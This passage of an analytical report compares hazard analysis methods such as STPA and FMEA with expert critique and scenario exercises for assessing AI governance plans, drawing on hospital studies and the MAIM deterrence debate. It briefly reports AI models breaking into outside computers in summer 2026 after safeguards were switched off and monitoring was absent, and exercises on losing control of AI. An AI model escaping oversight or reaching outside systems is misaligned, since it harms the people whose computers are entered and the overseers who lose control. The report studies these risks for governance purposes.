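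The nuclear comparison has the best design, because specialists in each method analysed the same plant and those who used STPA did not know about the accident. STPA found an accident that the other methods missed, which shows that it can find more, but it may also have missed something they found. In the missile defence case, the other analyses were already finished, so any new flaw counted in favour of STPA. Two capable people with three months to look for flaws might well have found some of the same ones without STPA.

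The primer also describes two one-day workshops, which come closest to addressing the question about expert critique. Engineers learned STPA in the morning and applied it in the afternoon to systems they were designing or evaluating. In both workshops they found safety flaws they had not noticed before, even though they knew their systems well. However, neither workshop had a comparison group, and engineers who spend an afternoon looking for flaws may find some with any method or without one.

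Leveson reports that STPA did better in each of the real-world comparisons. Such consistent results are unusual, and in software inspection the results became much less clear once other researchers repeated the experiments. A stronger test would be a comparison run by outsiders that checked whether the older methods found anything STPA missed.

### The number of findings and their importance

An example in *An STPA Primer* shows how quickly a count of findings can grow as the description becomes finer. A controller opens the doors of a train. The analyst has to decide when it is dangerous not to open them, which depends on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at the platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Merging the cases where some of these make no difference leaves six rows, and two of them are hazardous:

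- The train has stopped at a platform and somebody is caught in the doorway.
- The train has stopped and there is an emergency.

Without the merging, there are 16 rows, five of them hazardous. The primer then replaces the four conditions with readings from ten sensors, such as smoke detectors and speed sensors. With two possible values for each sensor, there are 1,024 combinations, many of them hazardous. All three versions describe the same two dangers. According to the primer, it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to read the largest table, which is meant for software that can condense it again.

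The same example shows how careful enumeration can be useful. An analyst may list the door as open or closed and think that covers everything. Checking whether the list is complete brings up the partly open door, which could be critical and is a more useful finding than hundreds of rows about smoke detectors.

The total of 175 scenarios for the blood gas analyser, against 75 from the FMEA, is therefore weak evidence by itself. More importantly, nine of the 175 led to the behaviour for which the manufacturer had to recall the device, while the FMEA had missed the scenario behind the recall. Leveson says that the nuclear analysts did not know about the accident at the plant, but does not say whether the person who analysed the recalled device knew what had gone wrong. If so, the nine scenarios are much less impressive.

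The missile defence case is better evidence that the findings were important, although it has no comparison group. The people responsible for the system considered the problems serious enough to delay deployment for six months while engineers fixed them. The problems included cases missing from the software requirements and subtle errors in the timing of messages between components. Nobody has reported an AI company delaying anything because of a hazard analysis of its safety framework.

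The software experiments have the same problem as the raw counts. Porter and Votta gave each fault equal weight, so information in the wrong section of a specification counted as much as a missing function. A team could raise its score by finding trivial faults. Usage-based reading at least directs reviewers toward the defects that matter most to users. An experiment on governance plans would also have to account for severity, for example by having judges rate each weakness.

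### From specifications and aircraft to institutions

Like an AI governance plan, a requirements specification is a text about what ought to happen, and many of its faults are things the writers forgot or left ambiguous. The most plausible new findings about the White House accord and the safety frameworks were also omissions. The experiments on reading are therefore fairly relevant to weaknesses that are visible in a plan's text.

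These experiments are weaker evidence of how much experts would find. The readers had two hours with an unfamiliar document written largely in a special tabular notation. Critics of AI policy may have followed a company for years, and they know about incidents, personalities and broken promises that the text leaves out. This knowledge could make unaided experts much better than the developers at Lucent, leaving less for a procedure to add, but it could also make them overconfident about the sections they think they know. Porter and Votta acknowledge that reviewers in industry may know more about a document's subject than their students did, but they did not measure how much this helps.

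Faults are also easier to agree on in software. The researchers could list 42 of them in a specification and mark any other complaint as mistaken. With a governance plan, people will disagree over whether a feature is a fault. Some would consider a chief executive's power to overrule safety advisers a serious weakness, and others a normal way to run a company.

The aircraft evidence is also relevant to institutions. Part of what went wrong over Lake Constance was that a pilot received conflicting orders from two authorities he was meant to obey. The controller also had no direct information about the instructions TCAS was giving the pilots. The designers had known that this gap might cause problems, but accepted it for technical reasons. An analyst looks for the same kinds of weakness, missing feedback and conflicting orders, in the control structure of an AI company. But the TCAS comparison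 doesn't show what share of a company's weaknesses an analysis would uncover.

The poor results for general checklists probably carry over as well. In the 1970s, an engineer named Johnson tried to extend fault trees to management in a technique called MORT (Management Oversight and Risk Tree). It became a list of hundreds of questions, such as whether supervisors had enough training and whether top executives visibly cared about safety. Leveson accepts that such a list can be very useful after an accident, but argues that the questions work for every organisation only because they are so general, which limits their value for finding hazards in a particular one. For example, it is easy to answer "yes" when asked whether a company has a good safety culture.

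Leveson's 2004 report also applies STPA to a public institution, the drinking-water system of Ontario, Canada. The hazard was that the public might drink contaminated water. Her group started with two constraints: water quality must not fall to a level that harms health, and if it does, public health measures such as advice to boil water must reduce people's exposure. The group then worked out what each ministry and local body should be responsible for, and compared this design with the arrangements at the time of a serious contamination accident.

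The second constraint is the same kind as the one that exposed the accord's missing duty to warn. But the Ontario analysis did not test whether STPA can discover weaknesses, because the group had learned much of what it knew about the system from a very comprehensive report on that accident. The analysis shows that people can use STPA on ministries and local utilities, but not whether it finds weaknesses there that experts would miss. On that question, the NASA comparison, despite its flaws, is still better evidence than anything from software or aircraft.

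## Do different analysts agree, and do their results match later failures?

The MIT group's list for NASA would be more credible if a separate team using the same method had produced a similar one. If the findings depend mainly on who does the analysis, a company that commissions one is paying for those analysts' opinions in a more organized format. The findings also need to include the failures that later occur. A board that sees a long table of findings can come to believe the analysts have thought of everything, and may then stop looking for what they missed.

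Most of the evidence on both points comes from hospitals, where several teams have analysed the same routine and staff record what goes wrong. Agreement between teams ranged from poor to fairly good, and in one study two teams' lists covered 59 per cent of the recorded incidents. For AI governance plans, there are hardly any such measurements of either hazard analysis or expert critique.

### Two teams, one routine

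In 2009, two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The 14 participants came from several professions. Shebl, Franklin and Barber later checked the results in several ways (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). The teams described the routine in much the same way, and each listed about 50 ways it could fail, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists.

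The two teams also rated the failures very differently. In this kind of FMEA, a team scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would detect it, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, a summary for medical laboratories, gives the two teams' totals as 1,165 and 4,518, or averages of about 23 and 90 per failure. A manager with money for only a few improvements would have received different advice from each team.

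Shebl and colleagues think multiplying the scores is invalid even when teams agree on them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. A mild, frequent failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does a severe, rare failure scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity of each by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216. Ranking the weaknesses in a safety framework this way would rely on the same arithmetic.

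A study in Sri Lanka found more agreement. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how one hospital in Colombo dispenses medicines to outpatients. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and the researchers report that 69 of the 90 were common to both.

The two studies count agreement differently, so their published figures are not comparable. The 17 per cent reported for the English teams is the 17 shared failures divided by all 100 entries. The Colombo figure counts every entry that had a counterpart on the other list. When Anjalee and colleagues merged the 69 entries, they found 24 shared failures, 10 that only one team had found and, by subtraction, 11 that only the other had found. The table uses the same measure for both studies, on the assumption that each shared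 failure took up one entry on each English list.

| Measure of agreement | English hospitals | Colombo hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that the other team also had | 34 of 100 | 69 of 90 |
| Distinct failures that both teams found | 17 of 83 | 24 of 45 |

The Colombo teams still agreed far more, on 53 per cent of distinct failures against 20, but they had a lot in common beforehand. All the participants were pharmacists in one department, they had attended the same medication safety workshop five months earlier, and one researcher facilitated every meeting of both teams. Shared training can lead two teams to identify the same real failures and also to miss the same ones. Two teams of AI safety researchers who read the same papers would probably agree fairly well for both reasons. Even in Colombo, the ratings differed. One team gave a risk number of 30 to a pharmacist picking up the wrong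 pre-packed medicine, and the other gave it 12.

### Tests of STPA and related methods

Human-factors researchers tested STPA and two other methods that examine a system as a whole, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants applied a method on two occasions. The researchers measured consistency by comparing each person's two analyses, and accuracy by comparing those analyses with a reference analysis. People using STPA listed the most risks. Consistency and accuracy were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between the methods.

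The consistency test compared each person's analysis with the same person's repeat of it, so it did not measure whether two different people using STPA would agree. Two people would presumably agree less than one person repeating an analysis, who brings the same knowledge and habits to it both times.

Accuracy in this kind of study has a precise meaning. The researcher compares a participant's list with the reference and counts hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (F) and correct rejections (R), which are possible risks that both left out. For Net-HARMS, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combined the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

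MCC = (H × R − M × F) / √[(H + M)(H + F)(R + M)(R + F)]

A perfect match scores 1, and a list no better than chance scores 0. Suppose a method offers 100 possible risks and the reference contains 20 of them. A participant who lists 20, of which 10 are right, has 10 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 70 correct rejections, which gives a score of 0.375. Unlike the scoring in the software inspection experiments, this measure penalises participants who list everything imaginable. It requires a fixed set of possible risks, because nobody can count correct rejections without one.

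In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using Net-HARMS matched an expert's analysis poorly. But when specialists reviewed the "false alarms", they thought some might be credible risks, so part of the poor score may have come from omissions in the expert's analysis. This test is weak because it assumes the expert is right, which also makes it hard to tell whether a procedure improves on expert judgement.

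Participants did no better when analysing past accidents. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) tested three accident investigation methods, including CAST, which is based on the same accident model as STPA. None reached satisfactory accuracy when compared with an expert analysis.

These results fit poorly with Leveson's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, at least when ordinary users apply it. Her best comparisons involved experienced analysts, who may well do better than the participants in these tests. If so, the method's success depends partly on who uses it.

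### What a small overlap implies

Low agreement can mean that each team is producing noise, or that there are many real weaknesses and each team is finding different ones. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to estimate how many there are.

In one study, two groups of five staff analysed a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group used a version of FMEA for health care. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of guided brainstorming in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two hours. With partial matches counted as half, the FMEA group found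 37 per cent of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32 per cent of the FMEA group's.

The disagreement extended to the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work. Seven of these had no match on the SWIFT list and five had only a partial match. Different people used the two methods for different lengths of time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the time spent.

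Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Potts and colleagues used this method on the two lists. The lists contained 72 and 61 risks, with about 23 matches, so the estimated total is 72 × 61 ÷ 23, or about 191. Their slightly refined formula gives 190. By that estimate, the FMEA group found 38 per cent of the risks, the SWIFT group found 32 per cent, and the two groups together found about 58 per cent.

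The estimate assumes that the two groups find risks independently. Obvious risks probably appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. If the methods lead the groups to look in different places, the total is too high. The estimate also leaves out risks that neither group could have found, such as those outside the diagram both used.

If many of the unmatched findings are real, it makes sense to run the analysis more than once and combine the lists. Dallat and Salmon found that pooling participants' analyses significantly improved their match with the expert's. Pooling would also make the result less dependent on any one analyst, but the longer list would take more work to check.

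The NASA comparison looks unusual next to the warfarin study, where the groups caught about a third of each other's risks. The MIT list supposedly included all of NASA's. By the fish-counting logic, the MIT group would then have found nearly every risk, which makes it more likely that its broad entries were counted as covering NASA's narrow ones.

Deciding which risks match across lists takes judgement. Two of the warfarin researchers did this separately, and their first attempt had a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which the researchers called moderate. They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining differences by discussion. Any comparison of a hazard analysis with expert critique would need the same care.

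Nobody appears to have given two teams the same AI safety framework and compared the hazards they found, although the documents are public and the experiment would be fairly easy to run. For AI governance, there is only a prediction by Carlucci and colleagues that other analysts would find different hazards. They call their results "one defensible application of each method" and regard such variation as normal for these methods rather than a fault in their work. The hospital studies suggest they are right to expect it.

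### Recorded incidents

Shebl and colleagues checked the English antibiotic teams' results against reports in the trust's incident database from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 52 reports involving the two drugs, 22 fell within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of the 22, or 59 per cent, were of types the teams had listed.

Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, where a patient did not receive the drug at all. This was the most common type of report, yet neither team had listed it. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. It is odd that two teams of health workers overlooked omitted doses. STPA's question about directives that are not given is meant to catch such omissions, so an analyst using STPA might have done better, but nobody tested that.

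With so few incidents, the figure is imprecise. A standard 95 per cent interval for 13 out of 22 runs from about 39 to 77 per cent. The study also did not test prediction, because the incidents had occurred before the teams finished their work. The teams' task was harder in one respect, because they relied on their own experience, even though colleagues had already recorded the incidents in a database. Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams need other sources of information. A company analysing its own safety framework could start with its log of incidents and near misses.

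The teams' scores also matched the records poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams rated most severities between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the database recorded only minor harm or none. Some of this gap may exist because staff don't report every mistake, and because a report describes what happened to one patient, whereas the teams may have imagined the worst case.

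Potts and colleagues compared their two lists with several years of other safety work at the warfarin service, including investigations of critical incidents, staff interviews and the meetings of its governance board. They reported the comparison as a narrative, without a percentage. The largest gap in the lists was communication with other services, especially family doctors. Neither list covered it in much depth, although the investigations and interviews had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations.

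The cause was the task diagram, which covered only what the service itself controlled. The format also excluded at least one known problem. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety concern, but left it out of the results because it did not fit the structure.

An analysis of an AI company can go wrong in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary at the edge of the company, which excludes an outside evaluator, a regulator and the owner of a hacked computer. If AI governance resembles the warfarin service, many failures will occur where responsibility passes from one organisation to another.

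The evidence that STPA anticipates accidents is mostly anecdotal. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* describes a new naval vessel whose positioning system relied heavily on software. The navy put it into service on the basis of the official risk assessment and ignored an STPA of the same system. Within two months the vessel had collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson writes that the scenario "sounds like" one in the STPA. Unlike in the hospital study, the analysis came before the failure. But this is a single case reported by the method's main developer, and she does not describe the STPA's other scenarios, most of which presumably never occurred.

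Her other example involves the Black Hawk helicopter. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two Black Hawks after communication broke down between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers. An STPA of a later version of the helicopter included such a loss of communication, whereas the official assessment rated it as fairly unlikely. Both groups of analysts could have read about the 1994 shootdown, so the example is better evidence that the official assessment was poor than that STPA can predict an accident.

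### Governance failures and official inquiries

The closest thing to a validation study for governance is in the appendix to *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies. The appendix describes an earlier system for classifying how governance fails. It covers 57 cases, 30 of them historical examples from fields such as finance, nuclear governance and public health.

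Le and colleagues describe each case as a chain from a gap in governance, through the movement of a danger and a failed control, to a harmful outcome. They assign each case one of seven mechanisms, such as a rule that arrives too late or one that nobody enforces, and identify a bottleneck, the missing element whose repair would help most. In their Ebola outbreak example, officials did not escalate early signals and the emergency declaration came late, so the mechanism is "governance lag" and the bottleneck is timeliness.

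To find the bottleneck, they score a measure on relevance, coverage of the right parties, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment, then multiply the scores. The product resembles the risk priority number, but they use it only to compare possible repairs within a case. They report that two other ways of combining the scores gave the same bottlenecks in the seven scenarios they tried.

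The main test against real events used eleven governance failures for which an official inquiry had identified what went wrong. The assigned label matched the inquiry's finding in eight. Random guesses among the seven mechanisms would match one or two, so the labels clearly do better than chance. But with only eleven cases, the 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate runs from about 43 to 90 per cent, and Le and colleagues themselves treat such small tests only as signs of plausibility.

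Other checks used language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 coded them again after seeing the facts of each chain but not the labels. The two agreed on the mechanism in 81 per cent of cases and on the bottleneck in 77 per cent. Most of the hospital teams had lower rates of agreement, but they had to think of the failures themselves, which is much harder than choosing from a short list to classify an existing chain. Both models also come from the same company, so they may classify chains more alike than two people would.

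In a stricter test, a model tried to refute each of the five links in every chain and rejected any link that lacked enough evidence. None of the 57 chains survived at first, but 27 did after Le and colleagues added a quotation, a reason for each link and a stated alternative. Some of the increase is surely legitimate, because the original chains left their reasoning implicit. But the increase also means that the pass rate measures how well someone has argued for a chain, and a persuasive argument can support a wrong diagnosis.

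Hindsight is a larger problem for the match with inquiries, because the models' training data probably includes these well-known failures and the inquiries into them. In a separate check on six recent policy outcomes, Le and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already had information about all six. Labelling a known failure is also different from predicting which part of a plan will fail. And because all eleven cases were failures, the test cannot measure how often the same labels would flag a plan that worked.

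Carlucci and colleagues used the record differently. They derived requirements that the published arrangements would have to meet to make sense, then used press investigations and other evidence they had set aside to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. This check can reveal that a company has broken a requirement on the list, but it is less useful for finding failures that the list doesn't cover.

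### Would expert critics do better?

There is very little direct evidence on whether experts who read a plan without a formal method agree with each other more than analysts do. Shebl and colleagues sent the finished antibiotic analysis to 56 health professionals who had not taken part, and only three replied, all senior doctors. One questioned the scoring scales, one was content, and one pointed out missing failures, including some in checking for allergies and recording a patient's weight and age. Three people are too few to measure agreement, but their reactions varied at least as much as the teams' lists. The third reply suggests that one knowledgeable reader can quickly improve a finished FMEA.

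In published criticism of the White House accord, several critics made the same major points about enforcement and unpublished audits, and most also raised something that few others did, such as the effect on smaller companies. This is weak evidence of how far they agree, because journalists and editors select what appears, and critics read each other. Measuring agreement properly would require critics to write separately about the same plan before any of them had published.

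Leveson gives a reason to expect critics to do worse than analysts who follow a fixed procedure. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, she argues that people often stop looking for causes once they find a plausible one, and that dramatic events come to mind more easily than slow changes. She argues that a fixed procedure makes them keep looking. This is sensible, but the antibiotic teams followed a fixed procedure and still missed the most frequently reported failure.

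The warfarin service offers some evidence that informal methods match later failures better than structured workshops do. Staff interviews and board discussions identified problems that both structured workshops missed. But the informal sources had an advantage, because they had built up over years and drew on investigations of real incidents, while the workshops lasted hours. A fairer test would give the workshop participants those records too.

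No study appears to have checked critiques of AI governance plans against what later went wrong. The break-ins of summer 2026 make a first attempt possible, since several critiques and at least one STPA of an AI agent inside a company were published in 2025. Someone who wrote none of them could record which ones described a model entering outside computers, and how specifically. A broad warning that companies might lose control of their models should get much less credit than a warning about an evaluation with a route to the internet.

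Starting before the next incident would be even better. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 dated predictions about pending bills, which they plan to score after the US Congress adjourns in January 2027. Critics and hazard analysts could do the same with the accord, each depositing a dated list of its weaknesses before the companies' board committees have had time to fail.

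## What do expert critics and scenario exercises find that hazard analysis misses?

Expert critics can reject the idea behind a plan, and scenario exercises can show what people do when they have to act under one. Hazard analysis is weaker at both because the analyst usually starts from the plan's goal and the parties it mentions. The best material for a comparison is a 2025 proposal for rival states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, which drew detailed criticism and a long reply. In several exercises from the same period, people acted out AI emergencies.

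### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival be the only one to have it, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to disable such a project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training and could escalate to cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, and to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that the threat of sabotage stops working.

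Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. Other critiques included Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in September with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds, but it quotes the critics and answers them one by one.

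### Disputed premises

Much of the criticism concerns the proposal's factual assumptions about AI and warfare, such as the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and could keep enough nuclear weapons safe to retaliate. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers total control.

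Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could grow enormously once AI systems do all the research on their successors, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". They also point out that most leading AI companies are planning for one. Neither side can settle this by rereading the proposal, because the answer depends on how fast AI would improve.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The MIRI essay notes that developers who discover interference can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide underground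 easily, that most companies' security is lax, and that fixing all this would slow a country down.

Some of the objections did not apply to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney checked it against seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including knowing who attacked and being able to strike back afterwards. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, MAIM relies on neither of these, because the sabotage comes before the rival has finished building anything. A checklist borrowed from another subject can produce false alarms, as a hazard analysis worksheet can.

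### Rivals' incentives

The most damaging objection from Rehman and colleagues is that a state has little reason to give in to a threat against its AI project. It loses the project whether it halts the work or ignores the threat and is attacked.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose finishing the project is worth V to a state, halting is worth nothing, and the rival sabotages the project with probability p. Let K be any harm the attack does beyond destroying the project. Leaving aside the money spent, carrying on is worth

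(1 − p)V − pK,

so halting is the better choice only if K is greater than V(1 − p)/p. If the attack destroys the project and nothing else, K is zero, and the state should carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage works half the time, K has to exceed V, which the proposal itself portrays as something close to world domination. The MIRI essay reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. Threats to delay a project are probably too weak, so a state would have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more dangerous. The essay does allow that cautious leaders may back down anyway if they think failure is likely.

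Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja still think most states would back down, but their defence is more modest than the original claim that no power would dare try to seize dominance. The objection made them clarify what the plan has to achieve.

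Other objections concern what a threatened state would do next. Mazarr argues that a state able to finish quickly could then block the other side's attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. In the discussion under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal agrees that a state could subvert it by dispersing its computers, concealing its progress or threatening all-out retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a long standoff would reward countries for building AI systems that strongly favour their own side while policing rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power.

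Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports them. It finds that the danger of escalation rises in an unrestrained race as well as under deterrence, but still counts that danger as a substantive drawback of MAIM.

### Politics and missing duties

Wildeford and Delaney think governments might never act as the proposal expects, because countries regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. They add that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat could look weak, even if a deal was in America's interest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

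Attacks on data centres have since become easier to imagine. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain early in the 2026 Gulf conflict. But Iran was already fighting, and those centres served banks and consumers, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas in peacetime.

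Critics paid much less attention to who would carry out the plan. The proposal mostly says that "states" will act. It is unclear who inside a government would decide that a rival had gone too far, who would warn the rival, and who would call off the sabotage once the rival had complied. *Against racing to AGI* comes closest to this problem with its warning that in any such arrangement there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that private firms make many of the key decisions about American AI, so a US government that wanted to back down would first have to make them stop.

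### What the procedures would have prompted

The table sorts the main objections and gives a judgement on whether STPA, FMEA or a fault tree would have led an analyst to each one. These judgements were made after reading the critics, so they probably overstate what the procedures would find.

| Objection | Raised by | Kind | Would a procedure prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI may not bring dominance | Wildeford and Delaney, Mazarr | False premise | No. The analyst would write the premise into a hazard |
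| Sabotage may only delay a project | MIRI, Wildeford and Delaney | False premise | Yes. All three ask what happens if an action fails |
| Halting costs as much as suffering an attack | Rehman and colleagues | Rivals' incentives | No |
| Each side hurries to finish before an attack | Mazarr | Rivals' incentives | Partly. STPA asks about late orders, but not about what a rival gains from the delay |
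| Deterrence rewards more aggressive AI systems | *Against racing to AGI* | Rivals' incentives | No |
| Leaders may find an attack or a deal politically impossible | Wildeford and Delaney | Political feasibility | Partly. STPA asks why an order might not come |
| Nobody can tell when a rival has crossed the line | MIRI, Mazarr | Missing duty to define and monitor it | Yes. STPA asks what feedback a decision needs |
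| Someone doesn't get the word | *Against racing to AGI* | Missing duty to pass on orders | Yes, in STPA and FMEA |

The procedures do best on duties and information. The critics had already covered information thoroughly, and the MIRI essay treats the lack of a clear line that a rival state could monitor as the plan's main problem. They wrote much less about duties. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if sabotage lasts too long, for example if malicious software stays in a rival's data centre after the two governments have made a deal. The control structure would also have shown at once that the link between a government and its AI companies was missing. A gap analysis would find within a few minutes that the plan refers to "states" without naming an office.

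Hazard analysis methods do worst at finding the reasons a rival would have for defying the threat. A fault tree can record a false premise, but the analyst has to supply it. Delaney breaks the dispute into three claims: China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, so the whole chain has a probability of roughly 25 per cent. In a fault tree with "the standoff does not work" at the top, the failures of these claims would be three causes joined by OR, and any one would be enough. The tree rightly makes the plan look fragile, but Delaney had to know the subject and read the debate to see that China's expectations belonged in it.

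The MIRI essay works through seven conditions for successful deterrence, such as whether the threatening state can monitor the forbidden activity and whether the threat outweighs the gain. These conditions come from research on deterrence, and they cover motives that STPA's general questions about timing and feedback do not. The experts' advantage here may therefore come partly from a better checklist for this kind of plan.

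### The plan's goal and actors

Analysts doing hazard analysis mostly take the goal and the actors as given and look for ways the arrangement could go wrong. In an STPA of MAIM, an analyst who accepted the goal would list a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a hazard and treat a sabotage order as the means of preventing it. The analyst would then recommend ways to make sabotage more reliable, quicker to start and easier to stop, but would not recommend giving up the idea.

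Delaney's advice depends on this choice. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, he suggests building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not giving them the highest level of security. For people with the opposite preference, he suggests hardening the data centres and threatening severe retaliation. Each group could carry out a hazard analysis without error and still end up guarding against what the other group recommends.

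The RAND critics then proposed different plans, which a hazard analysis worksheet cannot do. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would invest in intelligence, AI development and, above all, resilience, such as better cyber defences and disaster recovery. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

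STPA can partly overcome this limit because it starts from losses rather than from the plan's own aims. If the analyst lists nuclear war as a loss, the procedure will produce a requirement that states must not provoke one, and the plan's central threat may violate that requirement. The analyst then has two conflicting requirements and has to go outside the procedure to choose between them.

Unlike mechanical parts, opponents also adapt. A rival state will read a published escalation ladder and prepare for each step. The analyst can model the rival as another controller and redo the analysis after each of its moves, but someone still has to think of those moves.

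### Four kinds of exercise

Scenario exercises supply some of those moves by having a person play the opponent. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held two tabletop exercises in 2025 to test a working group's claim that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what losing control of an AI system could involve (IST, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). The working group consisted of technical and policy experts. The exercises took place in April and June and simulated a fast-moving emergency at a leading AI company (IST, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026).

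IST reports two findings, each in about a sentence. In its report, IST says there was a real gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences of losing control. In a later commentary, it says existing monitoring and response lag well behind what current and near-future models can do. Neither passage gives the number of participants or describes what they did in the game, so a reader cannot see how the players' behaviour led to these conclusions.

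An exercise can support the first finding, since the organisers can watch officials fail to understand what is happening. The second is harder to support with a game, because the organisers decide what the imaginary AI can do. Later events give the second finding some support. IST found that the break-ins of summer 2026 had three conditions in common: developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the models had a route to the internet. Still, many critics had given the broad warning that "monitoring lags behind" without a game.

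RAND's exercises have a fixed format and are more fully documented. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that the players in each one face an acute crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. One person plays the president's National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that considers national security decisions, and had to recommend how the US government should respond. RAND says in *“Day After” AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

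RAND writes an after-action report on each scenario. The report on Viral Uplift, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), turns the issues raised in the exercise into capabilities the government could develop, such as better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how AI spreads, and proposes playbooks for using them. RAND's Girven says the organisation will eventually combine the lessons from different scenarios. The recommendations are more practical than IST's, though a biosecurity expert could probably have suggested disease surveillance without the exercise.

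Intelligence Rising is older and closer to a conventional game. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Players act as the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build transformative AI. After 43 games in four years, its facilitators described recurring patterns: races between players were destabilising, cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, which is a good source for common patterns but a poor one for unusual events that happened once.

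*AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a shorter exercise, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office over a full day in spring 2025. It recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, and calls its findings preliminary.

### What play adds

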